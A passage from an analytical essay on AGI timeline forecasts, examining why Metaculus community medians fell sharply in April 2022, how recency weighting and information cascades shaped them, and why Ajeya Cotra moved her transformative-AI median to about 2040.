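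If the break came in December 2021, the results of spring 2022 could not have started the decline in the forecast dates. Someone in the thread suggested chain-of-thought prompting as an earlier cause. In this technique, which researchers were starting to discuss at about that time, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another possible cause is Gopher's MMLU score, which was better than forecast and also dates from that December.

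But the graph doesn't fix the turn to a particular month. Some forecasts from early 2022 were later than those from the end of 2021, which should not happen if the decline had already started. The fit was also sensitive to the data, as its slope changed from 6.5 to 5.5 years per year when the reader downloaded the data again. The result also depends on the kind of curve chosen beforehand, because a fit with one bend will always have a bend somewhere. A third participant preferred a sudden step in early 2022, with the forecast roughly flat or sloping slightly down afterwards.

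The step fits spring 2022 but not what followed, since the median moved from 2045 in April to 2040 in October and about 2032 in spring 2023. The table has no weak AGI readings between October 2021 and March 2022, so those readings are compatible with a turn at any time that winter.

The original plotter then fitted a line to only the forecasts from 2022 onwards. It fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on Halloween 2023. Although this line matches the readings of October 2022 and March 2023 to within about a year, its prediction was badly wrong. Halloween 2023 and October 2025 both passed, and the strong AGI question was still open on Metaculus in 2026. The lines show how quickly people changed their forecasts in one period, but not when a machine will meet the question's criteria.

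### Question 4815: a forecast of the forecast

Metaculus had also asked its users to predict what date the site's best forecasters would give, on 1 July 2022, for the first artificial general intelligence. This is number 4815 on the site, and its long title begins *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect* (2020). It opened on 15 July 2020 and closed to new forecasts on 26 April 2022, and 81 people took part.

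Question 4815 almost certainly tracked the weak AGI question. The strong AGI question opened more than five weeks later, so 4815 could not have referred to it. The title of 4815 also ends with "developed and demonstrated", the phrase used in the original text of the weak AGI question.

When the question closed, the median answer was May 2035, with the middle half between May 2031 and October 2040. Only nine weeks later, on 1 July, the top forecasters' actual date was June 2030, almost five years earlier than the median answer.

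Part of this is excusable, because Gato appeared sixteen days after the closing date and nobody forecasting in April could have known about it. The result was also less surprising when measured in probability than in years. It fell slightly below the lower quartile, and a well-calibrated group should see results below that quartile a quarter of the time.

The median of May 2035 is also odd because the community prediction for weak AGI itself was January 2032 five days before the question closed. The people forecasting question 4815 did not foresee a further fall, and they expected the top forecasters' date to be more than three years later than the crowd's already was. They may have thought that experienced forecasters would be more cautious. The top forecasters were slightly more cautious, as their date of June 2030 was about fifteen months later than the crowd's on 3 July. The group may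 also have expected the April drop to reverse, as the 2020 drop had. Or many of the 81 may have entered a forecast in 2020 or 2021 and never updated it.

According to *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, mocked Metaculus users for updating their forecasts on a question about weak AGI in "excruciatingly predictable" directions. He wondered whether they would do better if they had to forecast what their own forecast would be in three years.

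His complaint rests on a sound principle. Suppose that somebody gives a 30% chance of weak AGI by 2030 and is sure that next year's news will raise this to 50%. Then they already have a reason to say 50% today. For anyone who reasons consistently, the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later must equal the one they hold now. Changes should therefore look like a random walk, as likely to go up as down once one allows for their size. (This is exact for the probability of a given event by a given date, and only approximate for a median.)

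Question 4815 was close to the exercise Yudkowsky proposed, though over two years instead of three, and it did not give a better answer. One question with 81 participants is limited evidence, but the longer record doesn't fit the criticism well either. The weak AGI median fell from 2050 to 2032, rose to 2047, then fell back to 2032 and later to 2029. Anyone who concluded at the end of 2020 that the crowd's date would always move earlier would have been wrong for most of 2021.

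The essay raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky had not put his own forecasts on record, so nobody could compare his accuracy with that of the people he was mocking. That objection is fair, and it leaves open whether he had foreseen that the dates would fall in 2022.

### After 2022

The weak AGI date kept moving earlier for a few more months. The table's date of 30 October 2027 is from 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Leong (2023) wrote about both questions on 24 March 2023, the forecast date for weak AGI was a little over two years away, around the middle of 2025. The Decoder reported a date of January 2026 that spring, by which time 747 people had made forecasts.

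The crowd forecast has since returned to later dates. In July 2025, Metaculus had the median at 2 May 2027, with 1,663 forecasters. At the end of October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 17 October 2027. In a 2026 copy of Metaculus' question list, the median is 3 September 2027, and the interquartile range runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

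That is within two months of the date from December 2022. The crowd's date has hardly changed on balance over more than three years of rapid progress, so the time left until it has fallen from almost five years to about one. The dates that forecasters gave in spring 2023, when their forecasts were earliest, have passed with the question still open. Forecasters have also become much more certain, with the middle half of their distribution narrowing from eighteen years in April 2022 to about three now.

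The strong AGI forecast has moved earlier by a larger amount. In the same 2026 copy, its median is 8 November 2030, with an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036. The gap between the two questions' medians has shrunk from thirteen years in April 2022 to a little over three.

The dates still do not quite fit together. Metaculus users also estimate how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and their median in 2026 is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the date for weak AGI, gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the date for strong AGI, which ought to be easier to achieve. A reader of Leong's 2023 post had found the same kind of mismatch. Adding medians gives a rough date, and only 357 people have answered the question about superintelligence, compared with some 1,800 for weak AGI and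 1,900 for strong AGI.

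## Who was forecasting and how their forecasts were combined

The weak AGI median fell eleven years in about nineteen days in April 2022, but most of the forecasters may not have changed their minds. Metaculus gives recent forecasts so much weight that a few dozen people can move the median, even on a question that hundreds have answered. Some forecasters may also have been responding to each other more than to the new papers.

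### The weight of a recent forecast

According to its documentation, Metaculus calculates the community prediction from each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives newer ones more weight. A user who compared several ways of combining forecasts reproduced the formula. Each weight is proportional to e^√k, where k is the forecast's rank, starting at 1 for the oldest, and e is about 2.718. Metaculus then adds up the weighted distributions to get the crowd's distribution and takes its median.

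Metaculus also gives a rule of thumb that, on a question with n forecasters, about √n people have to make or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. The rule already applied in April 2022, when someone quoted it in a discussion of the weak AGI question.

The rule of thumb follows from the formula. Near the top of the ranking, moving down one place lowers √k by about 1/(2√n), so moving down √n places lowers it by about 0.5, which cuts a forecast's weight by about 40%. The newest √n forecasts hold about 40% of the total weight, whether the question has a hundred forecasters or a thousand.

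It makes sense to give recent forecasts more weight because many people forecast once and never return, so their old forecasts don't reflect later news. When the same user tested the methods on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions, weighting by recency was more accurate than no weighting, and weighting by each forecaster's past record was more accurate still.

One of Leong's readers counted 284 forecasters on the weak AGI question in mid-March 2022 and 354 on 12 April. That is a large crowd by Metaculus standards, since only a tenth of the 850 questions had more than 188. Suppose that the 70 newcomers all forecast after everybody else and that none of the original 284 updated. The newcomers then have ranks 285 to 354, and their share of the weight is

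(sum of e^√k for k = 285 to 354) ÷ (sum of e^√k for k = 1 to 354) ≈ 0.87.

The newest fifth of the forecasts account for 87% of the weight, and the newest 25 account for just over half. The newest forecast counts about 55 million times as much as the oldest.

This is enough to move the median a long way. Suppose the original 284 forecasters still gave a 30% chance of weak AGI by 2033, which is not an extreme assumption because the whole crowd gave 30% by about 2030 around 9 April. The combined forecast would then reach 50% by 2033 if the newcomers gave just 53%, since 0.13 × 30% + 0.87 × 53% is 50%. Seventy newcomers with a median just before 2033 could therefore have brought the crowd's median down to 2033 even if nobody else changed their mind.

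Metaculus now also limits the influence of old forecasts by automatically withdrawing any that the user doesn't confirm, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This makes little difference to the weak AGI question, which Metaculus opened in January 2020 and plans to close in January 2200. A tenth of that period is eighteen years, so a forecast from 2020 would stand until 2038.

### Newcomers or changed minds

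The 87% figure depends on the assumption that none of the original forecasters updated. An old forecaster who updates goes to the top of the ranking, exactly as a newcomer does. If just 25 of the original 284 had updated after the last newcomer arrived, they would have outweighed all 70 newcomers:

| Group | Weight if nobody updated | Weight if 25 updated last |
|---|---|---|
| 70 newcomers | 87% | 43% |
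| 25 original forecasters who might have updated | 1% | 51% |
| The other 259 | 12% | 6% |

A reader of Leong's post pointed out at the time that existing forecasters might have moved to earlier dates, or people who had always expected AI sooner might have answered the question for the first time. The number of forecasters rises from 284 to 354 either way, so we can't tell from the count alone who moved the median. He thought either change would be equally informative in a real-money market, because newcomers would have to bet money on their opinion. On Metaculus, a change in who takes part can move the date even if no one has learned anything.

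The question had 298 forecasters around 9 April, so at most 14 of the 70 newcomers had joined by then, but the median had already fallen from 2043 to 2039 in a week. The user who noted this drop said that people had made almost 18 predictions that week, which is about the number the rule of thumb requires. So fewer than twenty forecasts produced the first four years of the fall, and some of them may have come from people who were already forecasting on the question.

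The other 56 newcomers arrived between 9 and 12 April. By the end, the combined median was 2036. If nobody else updated, the newcomers then held 81% of the weight, so their own median must have been close to 2036. As a group, they expected weak AGI somewhat earlier than the crowd they joined, but not within a few years.

The median then fell further, to January 2032 by 21 April. The people who forecast after 12 April must have given distinctly earlier dates than those who forecast just before, although none of that spring's major results came out in between. A crowd's date can keep falling for a while after news because forecasts from before the news lose their weight only gradually, but that effect was too small to explain this fall. By 12 April, forecasts from before the 9th had at most a fifth of the weight, and removing them entirely would have brought the date down by perhaps a year.

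A dated list of every forecast, with a label for each user, would show how much newcomers contributed. With it, one could track the original 284 users separately through April and see whether their median fell. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* used Metaculus data in a similar way, comparing the community prediction on yes-or-no questions with the forecasts of a few accomplished users.

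Even the crowd's median without recency weights would help show whether the original forecasters changed their minds. MetaculR, a software package for analysing Metaculus questions, reports medians with and without these weights. With equal weights, the 70 newcomers would make up only 20% of the total. Even if all of them had been certain that weak AGI would come almost at once, the median would have dropped only to the date by which the original group gave a 38% chance, because 0.80 × 38% + 0.20 × 100% is about 50%. If the unweighted median fell further than that, some of the original forecasters must have changed their minds.

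Nobody appears to have published either calculation for April 2022, so although the community prediction fell by eleven years, the community may not have changed its mind by that much.

### News or an information cascade

The new results are the obvious explanation for the fall, since the median first moved clearly in the week PaLM, SayCan and DALL-E 2 were announced. The forecast date for strong AGI also moved earlier.

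Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was not sure that the results justified such a large change. They did not seem to him bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. If each had halved the remaining time, the crowd would have expected AGI long before.

One answer is that the results meant more together than separately. Each paper supplied a different ability, such as using language to plan a robot's actions or getting more from the same computation. A forecaster who had doubted that all these pieces would exist soon could learn more from several papers in nine days than from the same papers spread over several years. An anonymous post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about the risks of AI, made roughly this argument. Its author gave more than a 30% chance that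 five years of research would be enough to make the pieces work together.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the abilities combining easily, which other users of the site doubted. One accepted that PaLM meant faster progress in language models over the next few years, but not that this progress would carry over to the many areas where data is scarce. Another objected that all of these systems got their intelligence from human language and demonstrations.

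One online commenter suspected that many people shortened their timelines in 2022 because they had hardly followed AI until they saw that year's public results. If so, they may also have been reacting to GPT-3 and everything else since 2020, and most of the evidence behind their new forecasts would date from before April 2022.

Alexander raised another possibility, an information cascade, in which people treat the opinions of others as evidence and move towards them. The next person then treats those moves as further evidence, even though they add no new information, so fifty people can end up agreeing based on what two or three of them know.

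This was likely to happen on Metaculus in April 2022. Alexander noted that many of its AI forecasters also read LessWrong, and that a debate on LessWrong between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related forecast by a few percentage points. Early that month, Yudkowsky announced in a post a "Death With Dignity" strategy for the research institute he had co-founded. He wrote that he had become extremely pessimistic after a career spent trying to prevent dangerous AI, which he expected fairly soon and thought would probably kill everyone.

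Alexander thought the post said nothing new about timelines but affected people more than earlier warnings had because of its emotional tone. People who had been moderately worried a few months before were now very worried, and he was worried too. He did not know whether that kind of mood could change a forecast.

The anonymous LessWrong post followed within days. Its author claimed that AGI was two to five years away and called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that had put a lot of money and effort into AI safety, to sound a "fire alarm". The author retracted the call on 10 April after heavy criticism. Critics had warned that governments might respond with hasty, badly designed policies, and that people who raise a false alarm lose credibility.

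In the discussion below this post, one reader remarked that the Metaculus dates had hardly changed. Another replied that the median had just dropped by four years, and explained how few new predictions that took. The 56 newcomers joined over the next three days. Nothing shows that they came from the thread, though it could plausibly have sent people to the Metaculus question. Leong, who posted on 12 April, took his list of the papers behind the fall from an anonymous LessWrong post, probably this one.

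Several features of Metaculus make it easier for forecasters to influence each other:

- Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts do not bias later ones. By 2022 the weak AGI question had been open for two years, and newcomers could see the current median before giving their own.
- By default, the site lists questions by activity. A burst of new forecasts or comments moves a question towards the top of the homepage, where more people see it and answer it.
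- Users explain their forecasts in public comments. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls this a "feedback loop" in which forecasters learn from one another. That can improve the forecasts, but it also makes them less independent.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes the same pattern in its author's own forecasting. When a question attracted a lot of interest and reached the front page, he was likely to update his forecast, usually toward the crowd's.

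Forecasters also had little reason not to follow one another. In 2022, they could expect to wait ten years or more for the weak AGI question to resolve. One of Leong's readers pointed out that the question offered no financial reward, was on an emotionally charged subject, and let people signal that they belonged to a group. He could not tell whether the new forecasts came from careful thought or from panic.

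Even so, the evidence suggests that panic spreading from LessWrong was not the whole explanation. Many people in the fire alarm thread disagreed with the post. One strongly rejected a chance above 10% of AGI in the next ten years, and another put the chance of a similarly short timetable at about 10%. The newcomers on Metaculus did not follow the post closely either, since their median was probably around 2036 and the post implied AGI between 2024 and 2027. The median also kept falling for more than a week after the post's author retracted the call for an alarm, although not the claim about short timelines.

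Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of April's fall. The first drop, to 2039, coincided with the announcements and took only a handful of forecasts, so the papers are the likeliest cause. The last few years of the fall are harder to attribute to them. People who forecast after 12 April gave earlier dates than those who had forecast a few days before, although both groups had seen the same papers. The later forecasters had also seen a falling median, a good deal of alarmed discussion and, from 18 April, Alexander's column. Some may have been slower to read the papers, but slow readers would probably not be so much more impressed by them.

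A cascade makes the agreement of many forecasters weaker evidence than it looks. If the later ones mostly copied the earlier ones, 354 people might know little more than the first twenty. Their forecast could still be right. Three years later, one reader returned to the fire alarm thread to say that its author had been right and the critics wrong.

### Did Cotra's model pull the crowd's date later?

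Cotra's draft report could also have influenced the crowd. In the year after she released it, the crowd's date for weak AGI moved later, to within five years of her model's median. If forecasters had adopted something close to her date, that move would have had little to do with disappointing news, and part of the shortening in 2022 would have been a reversal of that move.

The timing is only loosely consistent with this. The crowd's date was still 2032 in November 2020, two months after the draft came out. It had reached only 2035 by early 2021, and most of the rise came later that year. Influential reports can take months to reach people, but so much else happened in 2021 that the dates alone are weak evidence.

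Forecasters would also have had to overlook the difference between the two events, since Cotra expected the system Metaculus described to arrive much sooner than TAI.

The best place to look for such an effect would be the comments on the Metaculus question, which numbered 565 by late October 2025. Comments from 2021 that gave the biological anchors model as a reason for a later date would support the idea, especially if the commenters had just changed their forecasts. Without such comments, the connection is a guess. It matters for the comparison with Cotra because, if her report had pushed the crowd's date later, the crowd's move to an earlier date and her own change of mind in 2022 would both have partly involved moving away from the same model.

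### Was the crowd simply late?

Yudkowsky's harsher explanation was that the crowd was only catching up, and that the April results should not have surprised anyone who had been thinking clearly. He made his remark about "excruciatingly predictable" updates on 18 April, the same day as Alexander's column, and later said that the evidence behind the crowd's shorter forecast had not changed his views at all. When the forecast date moved earlier again, he claimed this as a successful prediction, because his suggestion that Metaculus should forecast its own forecast had implied that it would.

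A critic replied that this was too easy to predict. He gave an 80% chance that the median for the strong AGI question would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would also move at least five years later. Both happened, as the median went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and then to March 2038 some time after that. When a forecast is this unstable, someone who predicts a large move will nearly always be right and deserves little credit for it.

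The same critic thought Yudkowsky expected too much of unpaid volunteers. Only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points on Metaculus, and one user had reached exactly 1,000 by forecasting on six questions. Most forecasters do not have time to reread the conditions and revise their distributions whenever there is news. This is a fair excuse, but it also supports much of Yudkowsky's point. If people are too busy to update their forecasts, the median will often be out of date, and an informed outsider could sometimes tell which way it would move.

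Gregory Lewis, another writer on forecasting, disputed the principle behind the complaint. He agreed that forecasters should not expect their probability to change on average, but pointed out that this does not mean the next change is as likely to be up as down. Frequent small changes in one direction can balance rarer, larger ones in the other.

His example was the French presidential election of 2022. In January, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Because Macron is the favourite, the next piece of evidence will probably be good for him. If it is, the forecaster raises the forecast to 63%, and if not, lowers it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60% (2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54%). The forecaster should therefore expect to raise the forecast two times out of three, so a run of small rises does not show that the forecaster made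 a mistake.

Lewis also explained why it is risky to judge a forecaster by how often the crowd moves towards them. Suppose that a crowd gives a 90% chance to each of ten events, and that nine of them happen, as it should expect. A second forecaster exaggerates the crowd's view and gives 99% to each. As the evidence comes in, the crowd will move towards this person nine times out of ten. Yet on a standard measure of error, where lower is better, the exaggerator scores 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because the one confident mistake adds more error than the nine small gains remove. The crowd's later movement towards Yudkowsky therefore does not establish that he was ahead of it on AI, though he may well have been.

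One of Lewis's readers accepted the mathematics but thought that steady drift was still a sign of slow updating. He guessed that a crowd that updated slowly was about twice as likely to produce this pattern as one that reasoned well, though he admitted that he had made the number up. If he was right, someone who initially gave a 50% chance that the crowd was slow should raise it to about two in three. It seems sensible to treat predictable updates in general as modest evidence of slow updating, but far from proof.

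Some predictable movement in forecasts about dates comes just from the passing of time. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day. The chance of rolling at least one zero in ten days starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% the next day, then to 57%, and eventually to 0%, even though nobody has reasoned badly. With the same die, the median date for the first zero moves later. The first zero is always slightly more likely than not to come within the next seven rolls, so each day without one moves the median one day later.

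If forecasters thought weak AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, their median date should have moved one year later for every year it didn't arrive. That would explain about one of the fifteen years by which the median moved later between November 2020 and October 2021. Lewis described an opposite drift, toward earlier dates. Forecasts of dates usually have a long tail into the distant future. New evidence usually favours the most likely dates, which are earlier than the median, and so moves the median slightly earlier, but an occasional setback moves it much later.

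Neither effect seems to match what happened. The crowd's date rose by far more than the passage of time required, then fell by eleven years in under three weeks. Lewis defended slow, steady drift against the charge of irrationality, but the April fall was sudden. Whether it came late depends on whether the papers were surprising, which his argument does not address. The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is that the crowd's date was 2032 in 2020 and again in 2022, so forecasters had probably been too pessimistic about progress in between. The misses on MATH and MMLU are evidence against it, because forecasters with money at stake were also surprised by how quickly language models improved.

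### A test for slow updating

If a crowd takes several days to absorb a piece of news, a rise in its forecast one day will tend to be followed by another rise the next. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for this pattern in the community prediction on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It followed up a complaint by Alexander, who had seen a forecast about the war in Ukraine fall almost every day and wondered why nobody had anticipated the next fall. Alexander suspected that the cause was the way Metaculus combines forecasts. If most people had said 80% before the news and a few new people said 10% each day, the average would fall slowly even though everyone who was paying attention already knew it was too high.

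On most questions, the author found the opposite pattern, in which a forecast that rose by one percentage point one day would on average fall the next. He attributed this to noise. On a question with few forecasters, one odd forecast can push the median up, and it drops back as soon as somebody else answers.

The questions with the most forecasts showed some momentum. The author estimated by eye that the correlation between one day's change and the next was about 0.1, so a one-point rise today would predict a further rise of a tenth of a point tomorrow, which is hardly useful. Over two days the effect disappeared, and forecasts tended to reverse slightly. He said he had needed to "torture the data" to find any momentum, was not fully convinced that it existed, and had little confidence that the result applied to any particular question.

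This counts against the idea that Metaculus users in general are habitually slow by a day or two. Alexander's explanation that old forecasts are responsible also looks less likely for a busy question, since the newest 25 of 354 forecasts hold half the weight.

The result is much weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI dates. The author tested only yes-or-no questions, whose probabilities should not drift on average if people reason well. The median of a date question can drift for good reasons, as in the die example, so the same test would need an adjustment for the passing of time. Averaging over 1,000 questions could also hide a few on which the crowd was badly behind. And the author looked for delays of a few days, while Yudkowsky accused forecasters of being years behind. A crowd that responded to every new paper on the day it came out could still be years off because it had started from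 the wrong date.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also found that community predictions were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. The movement did not necessarily cause the errors, because forecasters change their minds more often about things that are hard to predict. But the predicted date for weak AGI went from 2032 to 2047 and back in less than two years, so it belongs with the less reliable forecasts.

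## What Cotra said changed her mind

Cotra published her reasons, while the crowd's reasons for its April move can only be inferred from dates and numbers of forecasters. In her August 2022 post, she gave seven reasons to expect TAI sooner, roughly in order of importance, and some weaker reasons to expect it later. The four most important are changes in how she thought about the problem. Only the fifth and sixth relate directly to the results of spring 2022.

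### Her probabilities before and after

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2030 | About 8% (model only) | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

The 8% is the model's figure, not Cotra's own, and comes from Hadshar's comparison of timelines. Cotra singled out 2036 because Karnofsky claimed in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI arriving within twenty years.

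Her probability for 2036 more than doubled. To measure how strong the evidence for such a change would have to be, Cotra compared the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.538 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 3.05.

By Bayes' rule, this means that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That is not much evidence, since two heads in a row are four times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. If her seven reasons had been independent and equally strong, each would have multiplied the odds by less than 1.2.

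The factor of three also depends on rounding. The model's chart shows about 17% for 2036, which would make the factor 2.6. When Cotra read numbers from her spreadsheet to Filan in 2021, she gave about 20%, which would make it 2.2.

The odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5. Cotra added 20 percentage points to the period before 2036, taking half from the years between 2036 and 2050 and half from the years after 2050.

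Some readers thought Cotra's new numbers fitted together badly. Her probability of TAI rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year between 2040 and 2050. If 2040 passed without TAI, her figures would imply only a 20% chance of it in the following decade. One reader, whose own median was somewhat earlier than hers, expected to give a much higher chance in that situation.

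Cotra replied that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but that a steep drop was not necessarily a mistake. Developers were raising their spending on training very quickly, which was easy from a low starting level. If this didn't produce TAI, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s and could no longer multiply the amount so fast. Progress would then slow, and the probability of TAI would rise less each year.

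The reader agreed that spending would slow eventually, but pointed out that the curve would bend so sharply only if one were quite sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Uncertainty about the date should smooth the curve. That seems right, though Cotra gave a second explanation in a footnote. If most of the models that made her expect TAI soon were wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, under which the probability climbs very slowly. Reaching 2040 without TAI would be evidence that those models were wrong.

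Another reader noticed that Cotra's probability rose more slowly between 2026 and 2030 than before or after. She gave 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, and 35% by 2036. She conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high and that she was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028, though her intuition might be different the next day. Her inputs were so rough that her median could easily have been a few years earlier or later.

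### The seven reasons

| Reason, in her order | Kind of change | Part played by the 2022 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough for TAI | Rethinking | None needed |
| The first such systems need not learn new skills efficiently | Rethinking | None needed |
| A separate "GPT-N" anchor | Rethinking | Perhaps indirect |
| Investment and AI tools speed up research | Rethinking | None needed |
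| Deep learning kept scaling | New evidence | Some |
| Some benchmarks rose surprisingly fast | New evidence | Large |
| Computing was cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed | Error correction | None |

In 2020, Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers would be enough, because it would speed up AI development and lead to better systems that would automate the rest of science.

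In her simplified example, human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, but only one year if, from that point, they had AI systems working as developers that made the field ten times faster. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating every field.

A reader objected that computing power already limits researchers much of the time, especially in the large experiments that set new records. If they spent half of the ten years waiting for computers, speeding up only the other half tenfold would still leave five and a half years. The reader said the record scores on MATH and MMLU came from combining fairly simple techniques with massive computation. This is only partly true of Minerva, since its size mattered less than one might expect. But the general objection is a good one, and it matters because it applies to the reason Cotra put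 first.

**Less need for efficient learning.** The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs to get feedback on one training example. Cotra explained to Filan that a language model gets feedback on every word, while a model that plays the strategy game *StarCraft* might have to finish a ten-minute game first. Training with long horizons takes more compute because the model has to run for the whole horizon to complete each example.

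In 2020 Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly. To train that ability, developers might have to give a model thousands of long tasks, such as "master a hard video game from scratch". This assumption had raised her median estimate of the horizon to several subjective hours.

Under the lower bar, the first transformative systems could work without this ability. Programming has a huge amount of training data, including public code, companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result. An AI developer could make progress by trying many small changes to network designs and training methods. One reader doubted that such a search would find more than the easy improvements, and thought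 a new kind of learning algorithm would require something else.

Cotra had told Filan in 2021 that she would update most on seeing a model learn a task with an apparently long horizon using more or less compute than she expected. Her example was a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which a good player might work for an hour and get no score until the puzzle is solved. If a model could learn such a game with little compute, she would put much more weight on short horizons.

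Cotra put more weight on short horizons in 2022, even though she wrote that she had seen little sign that models could learn to learn with less training than she had thought. EfficientZero, which people had cited as learning Atari games about as efficiently as humans, needed a couple of hours per game just to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves. She guessed that a person would grasp these in 15 to 60 seconds. She was equally unimpressed by language models that pick up a translation task from two examples, because a bilingual person would understand the task at once. She would have counted as evidence a model that, after training on several games, could play a new one decently with a few hours of experience. Gato, which was trained on a much larger collection of recorded games, did not come close.

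**The GPT-N anchor.** In the 2020 model, even the short-horizon estimate assumed between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds per example, averaging about 32 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3's horizon was about one second. Cotra now gave significant weight to the possibility that training TAI would take only about as much computation as training a language model roughly the size of a brain. Developers could then train that model further by reinforcement learning, as long as this took far less data than the original training.

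Cotra said she had already thought of this in 2020 but had found it less salient. Costa's variant of the model, which put the median at 2040, had used nearly the same hypothesis by early 2021.

Cotra's 2020 report extended past trends in hardware, algorithms and spending as simple lines. She said she had not given these projections much thought, and that a better model would connect progress to the money and labour that go into research. If AI products became lucrative, companies would invest more and progress would speed up. AI systems might also take over parts of the research before they were capable enough to count as transformative.

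She credited Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, with working this idea out. According to the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, she moved to 2040 partly because she read Davidson's compute-centric framework ("CCF") and was convinced by it. This account is secondhand but agrees with her own.

**Continued scaling.** The 2020 model included an 80% chance that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough for TAI, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Deep learning didn't stall over the next two years, as it could have, so her confidence rose modestly. Even if she had become certain, and all of her 15% probability of TAI by 2036 had depended on scaling, this change alone would have raised that probability only to about 19% (15% ÷ 0.8).

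**Fast benchmark progress.** Scores on some benchmarks, mainly MATH and MMLU, were higher than forecasters had predicted in Steinhardt's contest. Cotra couldn't get expectations for such scores from her own method, which started from the computing power of brains. She joked that she would have to ask how well a mouse could code if people had bred mice for coding. She hadn't followed individual results closely and would have deferred to good forecasters, so she treated their surprise as her own. But she was very unsure how much it should change her view, and said she might be underrating it.

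Cotra had estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP of computing in 2020. By 2022 she thought this was too low by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten, equal to about eight years of hardware progress at the rate she had assumed. She did not change that rate.

This correction may have gone too far. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with forecasts that superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) made in a tournament that ended in October 2022. Their median for 2024 works out to about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's original projection for 2025 was 4 × 10^17, and her corrected one would be almost 4 × 10^18. The comparison isn't decisive, because the superforecasters were asked about the list of widely used processors, not about what a large AI company pays.

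### Her reasons for a later date

Cotra also had reasons to expect TAI later, but she considered them much weaker overall than her reasons to expect it sooner. One was that Chinchilla implied a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

Cotra also considered how little companies had done commercially with language models. She had expected more products that were useful and not just novel, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had thought.

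A reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies like Google might be holding their models back for fear that harmful or embarrassing outputs would damage their reputations. If so, the lack of products was evidence of corporate caution rather than of the state of the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, so the lack of products soon stopped being a reason to forecast a later date.

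Cotra had also seen fewer lucrative products than she expected, which was in tension with her argument that such products would draw more money into research and speed it up. The two points are compatible if the products were only late, but anyone who gave weight to the shortfall should have expected the extra investment to come later too.

### How much came from the 2022 papers

Steinhardt's benchmarks are the clearest link between the 2022 papers and Cotra's new median, because Chinchilla and Minerva accounted for much of the surprise in the results. PaLM and Chinchilla were also part of the evidence that deep learning was still scaling. But Cotra ranked the benchmarks sixth among her reasons and scaling fifth, and Chinchilla also gave her a reason to expect TAI later. DALL-E 2, which probably impressed the public most, has no obvious place in her list.

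Cotra had explained in 2021 why impressive results should not change her mind much. Many people forecast AI by comparing what it can do today with what it could do twenty years ago and extrapolating. Cotra told Filan that nobody agrees on what to measure. Some people count the share of jobs that AI has automated and conclude that TAI is a thousand years away, while others say that vision, hearing and language are solved and only need to be combined. She thought people who reasoned this way were overconfident, and she had chosen biological estimates partly to avoid the dispute.

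Even without news, changing her mind about one premise could have moved Cotra's date by ten years, as much as it moved in 2022. She had given less weight to routes to TAI that need little compute because, if one existed, somebody would probably have taken it already, or at least have built very profitable products on the way. In the same interview, she estimated that dropping most of this assumption and expecting a more sudden arrival would have made her date at least five and perhaps ten years earlier.

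The list is good evidence that Cotra had a case for 2040 that she was willing to defend, and that most of it would have held without the papers published that spring. It cannot prove that those arguments caused the change, because people sometimes become convinced of a conclusion first and find reasons afterwards, often without noticing. She also didn't say how many years each reason moved her forecast, so nobody can check whether the reasons add up to the total change.

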